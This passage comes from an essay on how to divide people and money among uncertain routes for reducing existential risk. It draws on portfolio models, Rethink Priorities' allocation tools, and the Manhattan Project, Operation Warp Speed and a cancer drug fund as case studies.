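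Splitting the effort helps because it moves people from a route where they were adding little. When x people work on a route, one more adds 300/(x + 1000)² to that route's chance of success. If all 2,000 work on the treaty, the last of them adds about 1 in 30,000. The first person on research adds 3 in 10,000 to its chance of success. Research matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the treaty fails, so that person's net contribution is 2.4 in 10,000, about seven times what the treaty loses. Moving the first 500 people achieves four fifths of the possible gain, so a planner who misjudges the ideal split by a few hundred people loses little.

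The same example shows why Snowden's advice to small donors is compatible with an even split. If 1,500 people already work on the treaty and 500 on research, one more person adds about two and a half times as much to research as to the treaty, so that person should work only on research. The group ends up with a balanced portfolio because its members fill gaps, without anyone having to divide their own time.

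Splitting people between the two routes can be better even when one route is more likely to succeed. Suppose research has half the treaty's chance of success for any given number of people. The best division is then about 1,410 people on the treaty and 590 on research, for a combined chance of 22.1 percent. An even split gives 21.4 percent, and putting everyone on the treaty gives 20 percent. Putting everyone on the treaty is best only when research has less than about a seventh of the treaty's chance for any given number of people.

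Without diminishing returns, spreading effort loses its advantage. Suppose every 100 people add 1 percentage point to a route's chance of success, however many already work on it. The treaty alone then has a 20 percent chance, but an even split has only a 19 percent chance of at least one success, because both routes succeed in 1 percent of cases and only one success is needed. Independence alone is therefore not a reason to spread effort, but it helps by limiting how often both routes succeed. In the original example, independent routes with 1,000 people each both succeed in 2.25 percent of cases. The even split would do worse than the treaty alone only if the routes were so strongly correlated that both succeeded in more than 10 percent of cases.

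*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single risk over time. In its model, safety knowledge reduces the danger from AI by the same proportion at every later moment, so the value of a little more knowledge is proportional to the total danger still to come. In the basic version, that value falls to zero by the time development is complete, because the danger ends then. If the danger continues afterwards, the knowledge keeps some value. Other things being equal, this favours doing safety research early, since a discovery made near the end has little danger left to reduce.

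### Thresholds and necessary parts

Some routes don't have diminishing returns at the start. A lone researcher in a new field has nobody to learn from, and a treaty campaign with supporters in only one country may achieve nothing. Suppose the treaty and the research programme each need at least 1,500 people to have any chance of working, and that with 1,500 or more their chances are the same as before. Putting all 2,000 people on either route still gives a 20 percent chance of success, but an even split gives no chance because each route gets only 1,000 people.

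The equal-marginal rule fails here if applied mechanically. With 1,000 people on each route, one more person adds nothing to either, so the marginal contributions are equal, yet this split is at least as bad as any other way of assigning the 2,000 people. A planner therefore has to compare whole allocations, and someone thinking of joining a route that is too small has to ask whether others will follow. Spreading can become the better choice again when there are more people. With 3,000, putting 1,500 on each route gives each an 18 percent chance of success and an almost 33 percent chance that at least one succeeds, while putting all 3,000 on a single route gives a 22.5 percent chance.

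In AI safety research, partial knowledge of how to control an advanced system could turn out to give no protection, and only a mature method would. If so, it may be right to concentrate on the approach most likely to mature. But few people know how mature a method must be before it gives protection. A funder who supports ten tiny projects may be wasting money on all of them, or may not know yet which one to enlarge.

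A long list of projects can look like a diversified portfolio when it is a single plan that fails if any project fails. Suppose nobody can enforce the treaty without new ways of detecting violations, so the treaty and the research must both succeed. With 1,000 people on each and no minimum team size, the chance of this is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent. The plan still needs people on both, because dropping either would reduce the chance to zero. A rival plan with the same returns but only one part would have a 20 percent chance with all 2,000 people.

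Existential risks are a little like necessary parts, because humanity has to survive all of them. Suppose two independent risks each have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and each has its own route with the same returns as in the original example. If nobody works on either, the chance of extinction is 36 percent. Putting all 2,000 people to work on one risk lowers it to 32.8 percent, and dividing them equally lowers it to 31.1 percent. Spreading is better here, again because of diminishing returns. But if one risk is 20 percent and the other is below about 2.6 percent, it is better to put everyone on the larger one.

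Some projects reduce several risks at once and should be judged by their combined effect on all of them. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) models this for ordinary emergencies in the US state of Iowa, selecting projects to minimize the expected harm from many hazards within a fixed budget. The model often selects the most effective projects, especially those that reduce more than one hazard. If projects turn out to be less effective than expected, it selects more of the cheap ones that reduce multiple hazards. Iowa's planners have experience of many of their hazards, whereas anyone building a similar model for existential risks would have to guess most of the inputs. Even so, a project that helps against both engineered pandemics and AI should get credit for both.

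### Learning and shared mistakes

A funder may also spread money to find out which route to back. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, recommends trying many new charities and seeing which work best, instead of hoping to predict the winner. He compares this to algorithms that sometimes test options that seem worse, in case they are better than they look.

Suppose a funder can choose between two routes, each with an independent 50 percent chance of resting on a sound idea. An unsound route always fails. Spending the whole budget on a sound route gives a 40 percent chance of success, and spending part of it gives a proportionate share of that chance. Backing either route without testing it therefore gives a 20 percent chance. If a pilot project costs 5 percent of the budget and reliably shows whether an idea is sound, the funder can test one route and switch to the other if the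 idea is unsound, which raises the chance to 28.5 percent. With a third route to fall back on and time for a second test, the chance rises to 32.5 percent. If time is short and the funder has to run both tests at once, it is 31.5 percent.

This example has no diminishing returns, so the benefit of spreading comes entirely from learning. The example justifies spreading only for a short period, because all the remaining money goes to one route after the tests. It also requires a pilot that produces useful evidence. Tomasik makes the argument for donations with a strong element of feedback, as opposed to cases where donors give and hope for a good result. Work on existential risk often provides little feedback, because nobody can repeat a catastrophe to see which safeguards work.

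Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, bases a different argument for variety on that lack of feedback. In *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* (2015), he accepts giving to one charity as a good starting presumption. But he worries that everyone researching the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might rely on the same false assumption and waste their work without realising it. He therefore wants a wide range of people and organisations to study the problem independently.

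McCluskey worries about assumptions that no prominent person questions. He is less concerned about well-known disputes, such as whether an AI could improve itself very suddenly, because influential people on both sides will keep both possibilities in view. His example of an unquestioned assumption comes from Xanadu, the leading project in the 1980s to build something like the World Wide Web. Its developers assumed that the software had to make money, partly because few people at the time could imagine valuable software being free. McCluskey thinks this was one reason the project achieved little, though probably not the main one.

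McCluskey doesn't name an ideal number of organisations, but he expects returns to diminish once an organisation has more than two or three people, because founders influence its direction more than later employees do and because the smartest researchers are scarce. He also expects young organisations to be short of money, since donors wait for evidence of success and large grants can take months to arrive. He considers an argument that charities can become more effective as they grow, but finds it more plausible for groups that promote causes to the public, which gain from a familiar name, than for research groups.

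His own giving was less spread out than his argument might suggest. About 75 to 80 percent went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which he hoped would help people who might start new AGI-risk organisations. Ideally, he wrote, he would also support one or two new AGI-risk groups a year. He limited his advice to donors with more than a few thousand dollars to give and the time to assess several organisations.

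The Xanadu story shows that a whole field can share a blind spot, but McCluskey chose the example with hindsight. A donor who looks for unusual groups will mostly find ones that are wrong to reject the common assumptions. The number of organisations is also a poor measure of variety, since ten groups trained by the same people may all make the same error. Similarly, McCluskey expected a field dominated by a few funders to concentrate on fewer ideas than a field with many.

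### Disagreement about values and models

People can also disagree about what counts as the best route. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, faced this problem when choosing between global health, farm animal welfare and catastrophic risks. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, explained why it gave significant money to all three. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours a particular kind of giving.

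Karnofsky begins with the case against his own policy. Open Philanthropy aims to be neutral about risk, because doing no good isn't ruinous for a funder in the way that bankruptcy is for an investor. How much good a grant does can also depend enormously on which worldview is right. He cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages improve hens' lives by the equivalent of one hen-year for about a cent. The campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and none if hens don't matter morally. It would be an unlikely coincidence if the two causes did about the same amount of good per dollar.

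His main answer is diminishing returns. He guesses that once a funder gives tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others, so a standard grant to it does 5 units of good and the same grant to any other does 1. Giving all ten grants to the best worldview would double the good done by one grant, for a total of 10 units, while giving one grant to each worldview would do 5 + 9, or 14.

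The equal-marginal rule can improve on this even split. Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does about twice the good, which is roughly what happens if the good done is proportional to spending to the power 0.3. Under that assumption, the best worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53 percent of the budget, and the total good rises to nearly 16 units. If the only choice is between giving each worldview one grant and giving everything to the favourite, concentrating does more good once the favourite looks more than nine times as good as each of the others.

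Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. This concession is serious because his own comparison of hens and humans involves a factor of 10,000. On a simple calculation, someone who saw even a 10 percent chance that hens matter as much as people would expect cage campaigns to do 1,000 times as much good as malaria prevention. He replies that such calculations rest on very weak inputs and that, all things considered, he sees the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value. He admits that he finds this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally. A reader who trusts the calculation more than he does will find his case for spreading effort much weaker.

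He has another argument that doesn't require comparing worldviews on one scale. Before they know how much money each will have, people with different values might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others will support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person would do half as much good by their own values as they could have, while the others would gain far more. Open Philanthropy also wanted to keep skilled staff in several fields so that it could quickly increase its grants if it changed its mind about which worldview was best.

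The agreement is of little use to people who already share the single goal of reducing existential risk. They can still disagree about how the world works, and Buchak argues that an aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to divide money. Suppose one research programme can work only if a certain theory of machine intelligence is true, and another only if it is false. The programme that fits the facts has a 20 percent chance of success with all the money and 10 percent with half. If all anyone knows is that the theory's probability lies between 10 and 90 percent, giving all the money to the programme that relies on it yields a chance of success between 2 and 18 percent. Dividing the money equally yields a 10 percent chance, whatever the theory's probability.

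Someone averse to ambiguity will divide the money. Someone willing to name a best guess, say a 60 percent chance that the theory is true, will back the programme that relies on it and expect a 12 percent chance of success. The choice depends on whether the best guess contains any real information, and for many questions about existential risk it may contain very little.

### What the portfolio tools recommend

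Rethink Priorities has built several tools that turn these considerations into recommended budgets. One of them, the Portfolio Builder, released in 2024, divides a budget between global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk. The user sets how much good the money does for each cause, how quickly returns diminish, and the chances that the money succeeds, does nothing or backfires. The tool then finds the best division under a chosen theory of decision-making.

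Users who set the tool to maximise expected value often get a portfolio with only one cause. One example uses optimistic estimates for global health and animal welfare. For existential risk, it uses pessimistic estimates of the chances of success and of doing harm, but assumes a very large payoff. The tool still allocates the whole budget to existential risk. According to Rethink Priorities, this result holds under many settings, although it weakens if users worry more about projects backfiring, doubt that the field can absorb much money, or place a lower value on the future.

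With the same inputs but a mild aversion to making no difference, the tool instead gives existential risk nothing and divides the money between global health and animal welfare. It models this aversion by raising the chance of a good result to the power 1.54, so a 70 percent chance counts as about 58 percent, a 10 percent chance as about 3 percent, and a 1 in 100,000 chance as about 1 in 50 million. The rule therefore discounts a person's small share in a promising route far more heavily than the route as a whole. Greaves and colleagues criticised this aversion in the case of Rio and Renzo, so the result gives someone who only wants the world to go well no reason to divide their money.

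The tool is also a poor guide to choosing among routes for reducing existential risk. It assumes that results in different causes are independent and that nobody else is giving money. Rethink Priorities cautions users about comparing charities within the same cause, because their results probably aren't independent. Rethink Priorities also suggests working out an ideal division of the whole community's money and then giving to whatever is most underfunded, which is how a small donor would follow the equal-marginal rule.

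In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which collects donations and divides them between eight other funds. Three of these work on catastrophic risks, one each on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The recommended division comes from a model that assigns an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the model lowers the score of any fund that just received money, to allow for diminishing returns, so another fund may become the best choice for the next step.

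At its launch, the model used 14 worldviews, covering different views of ethics and of the future, and nine ways of combining their recommendations, with a weight for each. Some of these worldviews give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. Without them, long-term effects could almost entirely determine the results, because any meaningful weight on what happens after 500 years gives funds that prevent extinction a very large score. But a highly risk-averse worldview that gives even slight weight to the distant future may count against some of these funds, because a project that accidentally made extinction more likely would do enormous harm. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets users explore similar compromises between worldviews.

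One commenter on the announcement doubted that 46 percent of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects, given how much AI might change the world. The model already discounted the value of work outside AI by 40 percent to allow for this. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that he chose that figure after informally asking several people. He wrote that raising it to 90 percent would not send much more money to AI and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to work on biological and nuclear threats. The fund has since followed the model, and Rethink Priorities reported distributing more than $700,000 in its first round.

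For people who have already decided to work on existential risk, the most useful part of the recommendation is how it divides money between AI, biological and nuclear threats. Rethink Priorities is less confident in this division than in the rest of the recommendation, according to its *Cross-Cause Fund* page. The division depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each threat and how much particular projects can reduce that risk. Its *Methodology* warns that small changes in the threats' shares of the total risk can shift significant portions of the budget.

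## What happened when programmes ran several uncertain routes at once?

The best-known examples of pursuing several uncertain routes at once come from fields other than existential risk. The American government did this to build the atomic bomb, and again in 2020 to find a COVID-19 vaccine. In 2012, three financial economists proposed doing the same with cancer drugs.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Leo Szilard and other physicists had urged the American government to begin because they feared that Germany would build one first. A bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction, and a mechanism that brings the material together fast enough to explode. Uranium 235 and plutonium both looked usable. Uranium 235 makes up only 0.72 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the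 rest. Plutonium is easier to separate, but scientists had discovered it only in 1941 and knew almost nothing about it.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that officials on the US atomic bomb project at first backed five ways of producing fissile material and in May 1942 expected each to cost about $100 million. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes all five as ways of separating uranium, but two were types of reactor for making plutonium. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that dropping a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". His caution was justified, since the two favourites in December 1941 were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, and the project had cancelled its centrifuge plant by November 1942.

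General Leslie Groves, who took over as director in 1942, asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb. They said they were probably right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves could not plan factories on that basis, but he started building them before the research was finished. The table gives the main costs, in the dollars of the time, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

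| Plant or site | Purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Uranium, by gaseous diffusion | $512 million |
| Y-12 | Uranium, by electromagnetic separation | $478 million |
| S-50 | Uranium, by thermal diffusion | $16 million |
| Hanford | Plutonium | $390 million |
| Heavy water plants | Material for an alternative type of reactor | $27 million |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | $74 million |
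| Whole project, including other costs | | $1,890 million |

The three uranium plants took more than half the money, and K-25 alone cost about five times the early estimate for a single method. Yet by the spring of 1944, no method had enriched uranium sufficiently. The project had not pursued thermal diffusion because it looked too unpromising, but Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the Navy. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and then feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945, uranium was passing from the new thermal diffusion plant, S-50, to K-25 and then to Y-12, so the project was using methods first developed as alternatives as stages in a single process.

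Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. The favoured design was the gun, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. A small group worked on implosion, which uses explosives to crush a core of plutonium, and a smaller one studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war. In April 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor arrived, and it underwent spontaneous fission five times as fast as earlier samples. In a gun, this plutonium would start a chain reaction before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, the project had no bomb design that could use its plutonium, and it didn't have enough enriched uranium for the uranium bomb it had designed.

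Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. On 16 July 1945 the project tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert, which exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Three weeks later the United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and then a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

Suppose each material and each design had an independent 50 percent chance of being ready in time. With one material and one design, the chance of having both ready would be 25 percent. With two of each, and every combination usable, it would rise to 56 percent. If plutonium could not be used in the gun design, the chance would still be 50 percent, because implosion can use either material. The backup design was also cheap, since all of Los Alamos cost 4 percent of the programme's total.

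The Manhattan Project is one success, and later writers chose it because it was famous. Scherer found no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel routes, so nobody can say how often the strategy fails. The project also created a danger to humanity, the opposite of what a portfolio against existential risk is for, but it is useful here as evidence about managing uncertain research.

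### Nelson's theory of parallel research

Economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed a theory from this experience. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) described the strategy as pursuing two or more approaches until a clear choice can be made.

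Scherer reconstructs a worked example that Nelson published in 1961 about a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Flight tests then show whether the design is good or poor, with a 40 percent chance that it is good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes but finishes only one design, choosing a good one if it has found any.

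With one prototype, the average cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, so the average cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, which is $2 million less even after paying for the second prototype. The last column below adds $1 million for each month the aircraft takes, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
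|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

The last row was added by Scherer, who points out that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype and ignored the option of building one, testing it, and starting another if the first is poor. That option costs the least money but takes the longest. On these figures, it beats any number of simultaneous prototypes if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Nelson thought that more background research should come before development if time wasn't of major importance.

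The savings from a second prototype come entirely from the flight tests. If the tests did not show which design was better, the second prototype would add $10 million and save no time. The Air Force could still complete both designs and use whichever was ready first. This would take 50.8 months, the same as building two prototypes with informative tests, but would cost $180 million on average instead of $88 million. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson accepts that it may sometimes be right to develop several systems completely before choosing. The Manhattan Project did this with its two bombs, when its leaders cared far more about speed than money.

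Scherer also studied mixtures of the two strategies. In one of his examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and a manager wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops when a project succeeds. This plan uses about 23 projects on average, whereas a single wave needs 59 to reach a 95 percent chance.

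Running trials in waves also helps when each has only a 1 percent chance of success. In another of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and a success brings $25,000 a year until the twenty-fifth year. If all the trials must happen in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. If a manager can spread them over two years and stop early, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174, which raises the chance to 83 percent. The average time increases from 1 year to 1.42 years. Most of the extra profit comes from the second wave, and a third or fourth adds little.

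### Operation Warp Speed

Delay did far more damage in 2020 than in Nelson's example. The American government announced Operation Warp Speed that May, aiming to have hundreds of millions of doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two of its leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that summer that they wanted two candidates from each of four vaccine technologies, so that a fault in one technology would not make the whole programme fail. They looked for candidates that had promising early data, could enter large trials within months, and could be manufactured in huge quantities.

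The programme ended up with six main candidates using three technologies. By mid-August 2020, the government had announced commitments of nearly $11 billion to them.

| Developer | Technology | Commitment by August 2020 | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.48 billion | Authorised in December 2020 |
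| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | Authorised in February 2021, restricted in 2022 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Never authorised, though widely used abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $2.1 billion | Delayed, never authorised |

These sums cover different kinds of support. Pfizer paid for its own development, and its $1.95 billion was an order for 100 million doses. Other companies received money for trials and for factories, which began production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Groves had accepted a similar risk of waste when he built plants before the research was finished.

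The two candidates that succeeded within seven months of the programme's announcement both used mRNA, which had never before produced an approved vaccine. A cautious funder who backed only protein vaccines, which were older and better understood, would have waited until 2022 for an American authorisation. The variety of technologies therefore mattered more than the number of candidates. But the six candidates were less varied than they appear in the table. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, so they might all have failed if that had been a poor target.

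Economists thought governments should have funded more candidates. In *Designing Pull Funding For A COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), Christopher Snyder and colleagues modelled an international programme that would pay for late-stage trials and manufacturing through advance orders. The best version supported nearly all of the ten candidates they considered viable. It would have cost $110 billion on average and produced net benefits of $2.8 trillion, almost twice what they expected from an unaided market.

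When success is worth so much, extra candidates can be worth funding even though each adds less than the one before. If each candidate has an independent 20 percent chance of success, six give a 74 percent chance of at least one success, and ten give 89 percent. If a vaccine is worth $1 trillion, the last four candidates together add about $155 billion in expected value, far more than the government had committed to all six. Extra candidates also add manufacturing capacity if several succeed, which this calculation leaves out.

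### The cancer drug fund

Both government programmes spent public money. Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing biomedical research through securitization techniques*, asked whether private investors could be persuaded to fund research projects that look hopeless individually if the projects were combined in a portfolio. In their introductory example, a drug costs $200 million to develop, takes ten years and has a 5 percent chance of success. A successful drug earns $2 billion a year for ten years after approval, and those earnings are worth $12.3 billion at the time of approval. The expected return is 11.9 percent a year, but an investor who backs a single drug has a 95 percent chance of losing everything.

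A fund with $30 billion could back 150 such drugs. If their results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^150, or 99.95 percent, and the expected number of successes is 7.5. The fund could then borrow money that no single project could. Two successes would be worth $24.6 billion. If the fund promised to pay lenders that amount in ten years, it would fail to pay in full only if it had fewer than two successes. The chance of that is 0.4 percent, similar to the historical default rate on the safest corporate bonds. At the interest rates of the time, the fund could raise $16.8 billion this way, and shareholders would provide the other $13.2 billion.

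Fernandez and colleagues call the example grossly oversimplified and consider it extremely unlikely that projects would be fully uncorrelated. Even a small amount of correlation would make the bonds look unsafe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all 150 drugs share a fatal flaw, and that each has a slightly better chance otherwise, so the average number of successes is still 7.5. The chance of at least one success falls to about 90 percent, and the chance that lenders lose money rises from 0.4 percent to about 10 percent.

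The main results come from a more realistic simulation based on 733 cancer compounds that entered trials between 1990 and 2011. It assumes a 20 percent correlation between the values of any two compounds. In one version, a $15 billion fund buys 100 compounds that have reached the middle stage of human trials, and on average just under 8 are approved during the fund's life. Lenders holding the safest debt are repaid in full 99.9 percent of the time, and shareholders earn 11.4 percent a year. A $5 billion fund with 200 compounds at earlier stages of research earns shareholders 8.9 percent a year and also nearly always repays its safest debt.

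We can learn little from these results about how much correlation a fund of 5 percent projects could survive. Both simulated funds sell compounds that make progress before they become finished drugs, and many of their compounds have already passed early tests. The correlation is also an assumption, and the trial records cannot show how a new generation of drugs will behave. Fernandez and colleagues suggest spreading money over other diseases as well, partly because many cancer drugs act on the same biochemical pathways.

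They make a better case that a large fund would be quicker to abandon failures. A small company with one or two drugs tends to continue until its money runs out, because its employees' jobs depend on those drugs. A fund with 150 projects can stop one and move the money elsewhere. But they also cite a study of venture capital in which returns were highest for funds of $100 million to $250 million and declined for those above $500 million, as managers ran out of good companies to back.

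*Can Financial Engineering Cure Cancer?* (Fagnan, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) extended the proposal, and investors then tried smaller versions. The Swiss bank UBS raised $471 million for a cancer fund in 2016. Lo also co-founded BridgeBio, a company that develops many drugs for genetic diseases. In December 2021 its leading drug, for a heart condition, missed the first goal of a large trial, and the company's shares fell about 70 percent in a day. The trial continued, the company reported success in 2023, and regulators approved the drug in 2024.

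BridgeBio's shareholders had invested in many projects, but the value of their investment depended mostly on one. In research, a few successes commonly bring in most of the rewards. In the samples Scherer studied, the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for between 48 and 93 percent of total profits. BridgeBio's experience also complicates the advice to stop weak projects early, since a manager who took the first result as final would have abandoned a drug that worked.

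### How well the comparison fits existential risk

Nelson's conditions fit some routes against existential risk better than others. Funders can try methods against asteroids one after another, because astronomers can usually expect decades between large impacts. A funder who thinks advanced AI could become dangerous within a few years has a much stronger reason to pursue several safety methods at once. Early work on these methods can also be cheap, and a research group can drop an idea that fails in a small experiment. Funders have fewer chances to drop a failing treaty campaign early, because years of meetings may reveal little about whether governments will sign.

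Useful early evidence is often the hardest condition to meet. The Manhattan Project could test a bomb, and vaccine researchers could count infections in trials. Engineers can also test asteroid deflection, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. But for many safeguards, the only available result is that no catastrophe has happened yet. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and a safeguard may have halved that. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 90 percent if the safeguard did nothing and 95 percent if it worked. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the safeguard was 50 percent likely to work should raise that to only 51 percent.

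Without better evidence than this, a funder cannot get most of the savings in Nelson's example. Backing several routes may still make sense, but only as a hedge, and the funder would have to pay for all of them to the end. Researchers can look for intermediate signs, such as whether a safety method works on today's AI systems, but these help only if they predict performance in the dangerous case. A method that passes every small test may fail on a much more capable system.

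The lack of a central manager makes it harder to move resources. Oppenheimer could reassign a whole laboratory in two weeks, and Groves could order one plant's product to be fed into another. Nobody can order an AI safety institute to adopt a rival's method or to send its staff to work on pandemics. Small charities may also behave like the small drug companies that Fernandez and colleagues describe, continuing with a weak idea because people would lose their jobs if it were dropped.

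A central manager's misjudgement can also affect every route at once. Thermal diffusion was available in 1944 because the Navy had paid for research that the Manhattan Project had passed over. It cost less than 1 percent of the project's total budget and became the first stage of uranium production. This supports McCluskey's preference for variety, but a field with many independent funders usually lacks someone like Groves who can quickly expand a neglected option when it becomes useful.

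Budgets also limit the comparison. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the imaginary cancer fund needs $30 billion. A funder who can afford only three independent routes, each with a 5 percent chance of success, has a 14 percent chance of at least one succeeding, compared with 99.95 percent for the cancer fund. That could still be an excellent use of money, because preventing an existential catastrophe is worth far more than a cancer drug. But it will probably fail, and its supporters cannot borrow to fund it, because preventing a catastrophe would not generate profits to repay lenders.

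A failed route can also do more damage in work on existential risk than in vaccine development. A vaccine that fails in trials mostly wastes money, and regulators can keep it off the market. But research on pandemic defence, for instance, could release the disease it was meant to stop. The case for adding another route is therefore strongest when a small, low-risk test can reveal a fault before anyone relies on the result.

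## How can anyone estimate a route's chance of success?

Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi that splitting uranium atoms might start a chain reaction, which could make a bomb possible. Their colleague Isidor Rabi had already raised the idea with Fermi, who said "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which might then cause a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10 percent chance of dying of pneumonia.

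*Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* argues that Fermi's 10 percent estimate for a chain reaction was too low. Yudkowsky, who wrote it, therefore doesn't treat the story as a lesson in multiplying a low probability by a large impact. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but that meant little, because nobody would have expected a demonstration by then even if a chain reaction was possible. In his view, known physics suggested that a chain reaction would work, and only some undiscovered physical fact could have prevented it. He suspects that Fermi was acting the part of a serious skeptic and made the number up.

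Commenters on the post defended Fermi. The remote possibility was that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which no experiment had yet shown. One commenter quoted a history of the bomb in which Herbert Anderson, Fermi's young colleague, says that nothing then known guaranteed it. Many atoms also split when fast neutrons hit them but can't sustain a chain reaction, because the neutrons slow down too soon or other atoms absorb them. Uranium 235 is the only material abundant in nature that works for a bomb. Its half-life is 700 million years, compared with only about 2 million for the next longest-lived candidate, so the commenter thought it a fluke that the Earth still has any uranium 235.

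Another commenter argued that if chain reactions were easy to start, ordinary matter would have undergone them long ago. Yudkowsky replied that the most unstable materials had disappeared, but some of the remaining ones would fall just short of reacting, and people could purify and concentrate those.

Yudkowsky also asked why the arguments for doubt had given the wrong answer if they were so good. That is a fair question, but one outcome can't settle whether an estimate was reasonable. A die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on a one, even on the throws when it does. The chain reaction is some evidence against Fermi's estimate of 10 percent, since it was five times as likely on an estimate of 50 percent. But people retell the story because Fermi was wrong. If physicists gave ten ideas a 10 percent chance each and one worked, people would retell the story of that one. Yudkowsky asked readers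 for comparable ideas that had failed, and one reader suggested missile defence with beam weapons.

Fermi's actions mattered more than his estimate. Even at 10 percent, the possibility deserved urgent attention, and an inexpensive experiment could test it. Fermi had already proposed one to Anderson, and by that spring laboratories in Paris and New York had detected the neutrons. Most routes for reducing existential risk have no such test, so people have to estimate their chances of success by other means.

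### Multiplying the steps

One way is to list the steps that must all happen for a route to succeed, and multiply their probabilities. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The 7.7 percent figure in the talk about MIRI's work is the product of four estimates: an 80 percent chance that advanced AI arrives, an 80 percent chance that it would be deadly without safeguards, a 40 percent chance that there will be safeguards, and a 30 percent chance that current work will be the reason for them.

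The method makes disagreements easier to find. Yudkowsky thought 80 percent was too low for the chance of AI ever arriving, and he suspected that the speaker had unconsciously picked both 80 percent figures because they sounded reasonable. Raising them to 95 percent changes the result only from 7.7 to 10.8 percent. The two smaller factors matter more, because there is more room to disagree about them. Cautious figures of 60, 60, 20 and 10 percent give a product of 0.7 percent, while hopeful ones of 95, 95, 60 and 50 percent give 27 percent. A sensible person could guess either set, but only the hopeful one gives a medium-probability route.

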